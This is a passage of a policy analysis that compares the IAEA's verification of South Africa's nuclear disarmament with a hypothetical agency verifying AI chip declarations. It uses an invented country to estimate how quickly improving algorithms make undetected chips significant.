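The IAEA first drew what it calls the broader conclusion for South Africa in its statement for 2010. The Belfer Center quotes the agency as having found "no indication" that anyone had diverted declared material or that there was undeclared material or activity. The agency therefore concluded that all nuclear material "remained in peaceful activities".

The evidence sounds much like that of 1992, but the conclusion covers the whole country because the agency could by then search more thoroughly. South Africa had accepted an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that requires a state to tell the IAEA more and let it into more places. Finding nothing means more after such a search than after one limited mostly to declared sites. The IAEA wrote the model protocol only in 1997, and South Africa's took effect in 2002, so the seventeen years between the second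 and third verdicts are a poor measure of how long suspicion lasted. Kelley nevertheless expects verification to take decades in countries with larger nuclear industries and longer weapons programs.

The broader conclusion applies for one year at a time, and a state can lose it. For 2019, the IAEA (2020) could not repeat it for one state that had previously received it. For 2024, the IAEA drew it for 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, including Morocco for the first time. For 61 others, it reached a conclusion only about declared material. Because so many states are in this position, the lack of a broader conclusion is not an accusation.

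The verdicts of 1993 and 2010 also differ in how long they stay valid. The amount of HEU that the Y Plant made before it closed cannot change, so if the IAEA was right about it in 1993, it is still right. The use of the uranium can change, so the IAEA has to reassess every year whether it is peaceful.

### What South Africa kept

A state can receive the broader conclusion and still hold enough material for several bombs. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of HEU and still had HEU under safeguards in 2024. Kelley explains that IAEA rules allow this for any state that complies with its agreement, and that foreign governments decide whether to press for more. They trusted South Africa but not Libya, where the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride.

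Albright estimated that the most enriched part of South Africa's unused HEU would have made about four cores like those Armscor built, or more of a better design. BusinessTech, reporting on a 2015 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, said the stock was enough for half a dozen bombs and was locked in a former silver vault at Pelindaba. South Africa had once asked the United States to buy the uranium, but by then it was rejecting repeated American demands to give it up.

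The country kept much of its expertise too. Half the staff of Advena, Armscor's new weapons laboratory, lost their jobs in 1991, and Kelley says the better-qualified people in the program scrambled to find new work. The engineers who dismantled the weapons concentrated on hardware, paid little or no attention to computer codes, and spent little time on the AEC's records. Somchem, the ammunition plant, still had people who could do calculations relevant to implosion weapons. Staff also rewrote some documents to remove the secret parts and keep the rest for commercial use. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) examined the risk from these people fourteen years after the disclosure.

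Armscor's machine tools went to ordinary factories. They would have been of some use to a new weapons program, but its engineers would have had to cast and machine uranium again before they had a bomb. A state that gave up large training runs and kept its chips under inspection could restart much faster, because its engineers could begin a prohibited run the same day it expelled the inspectors.

### Verdicts open to an AI agency

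An AI agency could reach a "no evidence" verdict within a year. The IAEA took ten months from its first inspections, and an AI agency could spend that time comparing the state's register with manufacturers' sales ledgers and visiting a sample of sites. It could reach a stronger verdict sooner for large data centers, where inspectors can count the chips, than for small clusters. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives authorities two years to bring clusters of 16 to 100 H100s under monitoring, so an agency applying it could say little about them before then.

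The agency should also publish its margin of error, which the IAEA did not do in 1993. In the case of Morland, the invented country with about a million chips, the agency might find it reasonable to conclude that no more than 10,000 H100s were missing on the day Morland joined. That is less reassuring than calling the declaration "consistent" with the records, but other governments could work out what 10,000 H100s can do.

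Model weights need a separate verdict. Inspectors cannot draw up a balance of copies, so the most an agency could honestly report is probably that it found "no indication" of undeclared copies. If it included the weights in a general statement about the country, readers might think it had checked them as thoroughly as the chips.

### How quickly the verdict goes out of date

The IAEA's inquiry lasted 21 months, from the team's first work in December 1991 to the report of September 1993. The agency could take that long because an ingot missed at the start would have been no more dangerous at the end. Designers can reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs, but large savings are rare. South Africa's first device contained about 3.5 times as much uranium-235 as might be needed for the implosion weapon Cochran considered. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given AI capability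 falls by a factor of six each year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 3.5 in a little over eight months.

Suppose inspectors miss 10,000 chips when Morland joins. After *t* years, the number of chips that can do what those 10,000 could do at entry is

10,000 / 6*ᵗ*.

At 21 months, *t* is 1.75 and 6*ᵗ* is about 23, so about 430 chips can do what took 10,000 at entry. (With the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite, it would take about 1,500.) Morland's hidden chips are now as useful as 230,000 would have been at entry. Other people may no longer need to hide theirs, because if the agreement exempts clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips, anyone can lawfully own more than enough for the same work. A 430-chip cluster would draw less than half a megawatt, far too little for satellites to find reliably.

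The same arithmetic determines how long the verdict stays valid. The highest training limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, 10²⁷ FLOP, is about 32 times what 10,000 H100s could perform in 90 days. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, they make up that factor of 32 in ln 32 / ln 6 years, or about 23 months. After that, the missing chips could train in 90 days a model that would have required a prohibited run when Morland joined. If the inquiry took 21 months, the finding that no more than 10,000 chips were missing would be reassuring for about two more months.

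| Chips missing at entry | Months until they matter, at sixfold a year | At threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 39 | 63 |
| 100 | 54 | 88 |

Finding nine tenths of the missing chips therefore gains about 15 months at the faster rate. A violator who trained for a year instead of 90 days would need algorithms to improve for only 14 months, so the verdict would be out of date before the inspectors had finished.

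These figures are rough and probably somewhat pessimistic, because they assume that a secret project benefits from every improvement. Leading companies keep some methods private, and some methods may help only in very large runs. The rate could also slow. A sixfold yearly fall could not plausibly continue for 19 years, the time between South Africa's accession and its first broader conclusion, because it would shrink 10²⁷ FLOP to less than 2 × 10¹², which a phone can perform in seconds. Even so, an AI agency could not plan on having 19 years to reach a similar conclusion.

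A fixed limit on training compute stays legally clear but protects less over time. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, then after 21 months a run of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would produce what had taken 10²⁷. The two proposals with the highest limit also require a license for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, as a second safeguard. The draft by Scher and colleagues likewise leaves a factor of 100 between the runs it prohibits and those that need no approval. At the same rate, that margin lasts 31 months, after which a developer could reach the originally prohibited capability without approval.

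Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even an unchanged limit becomes harder to enforce as chips get faster and developers learn to spread training over scattered machines, including ones with consumer graphics cards.

### Provisional membership, staged benefits and repeated declarations

Under provisional membership, a state would have all the duties of a member from the first day but would gain full status only when the agency reached the equivalent of "reasonable to conclude". This would make other governments less likely to mistake a signature for a verified declaration. South Africa, by contrast, was a full party to the NPT for more than two years before the IAEA's second verdict.

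The weakness of this arrangement is that somebody has to decide when the provisional period ends. A rival could keep Morland waiting by raising one "unsettled issue" after another. The agency could limit this by closing its list of questions on a fixed date, unless it had new evidence. Hidden chips would not become less useful during a long provisional period, though, and could become more useful.

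Staged benefits would give a state a reason to keep helping, which Libya no longer had once sanctions ended. Morland might gain some access to foreign computing power when its register matched the sales ledgers, more after site visits, and the rest after the stronger verdict. Rented time in another member's data center would be a safer reward than shipments of chips, because the host can switch it off. Chips are hard to take back, and each shipment would add to what Morland could misuse. Neither reward would tempt a country that makes enough chips of its own.

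Of the three, only repeated declarations deal directly with improving algorithms, because each new declaration can cover smaller clusters than the last. Scher and colleagues already propose that states update their registers at least every 90 days. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by 36 percent in 90 days. A limit that began at 1,000 chips would have to drop to about 640 at the first update and about 170 after a year.

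Repetition also makes lying harder, since a state has to keep its hidden chips out of every new list even as the officials who prepare the lists change. But a search that missed a building the first time may well miss it again for the same reason. Honest mistakes would also become more common, because the limit would fall by a factor of 100 in 31 months, which could take it from 10-megawatt data centers to the far more numerous 0.1-megawatt ones.

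The strongest arrangement would probably let a state keep its access to foreign computing only while the agency could renew its finding under the latest limit, much as the IAEA renews the broader conclusion each year. But a year may be too long between renewals, because any chips the agency missed the last time would by then be about six times as useful.
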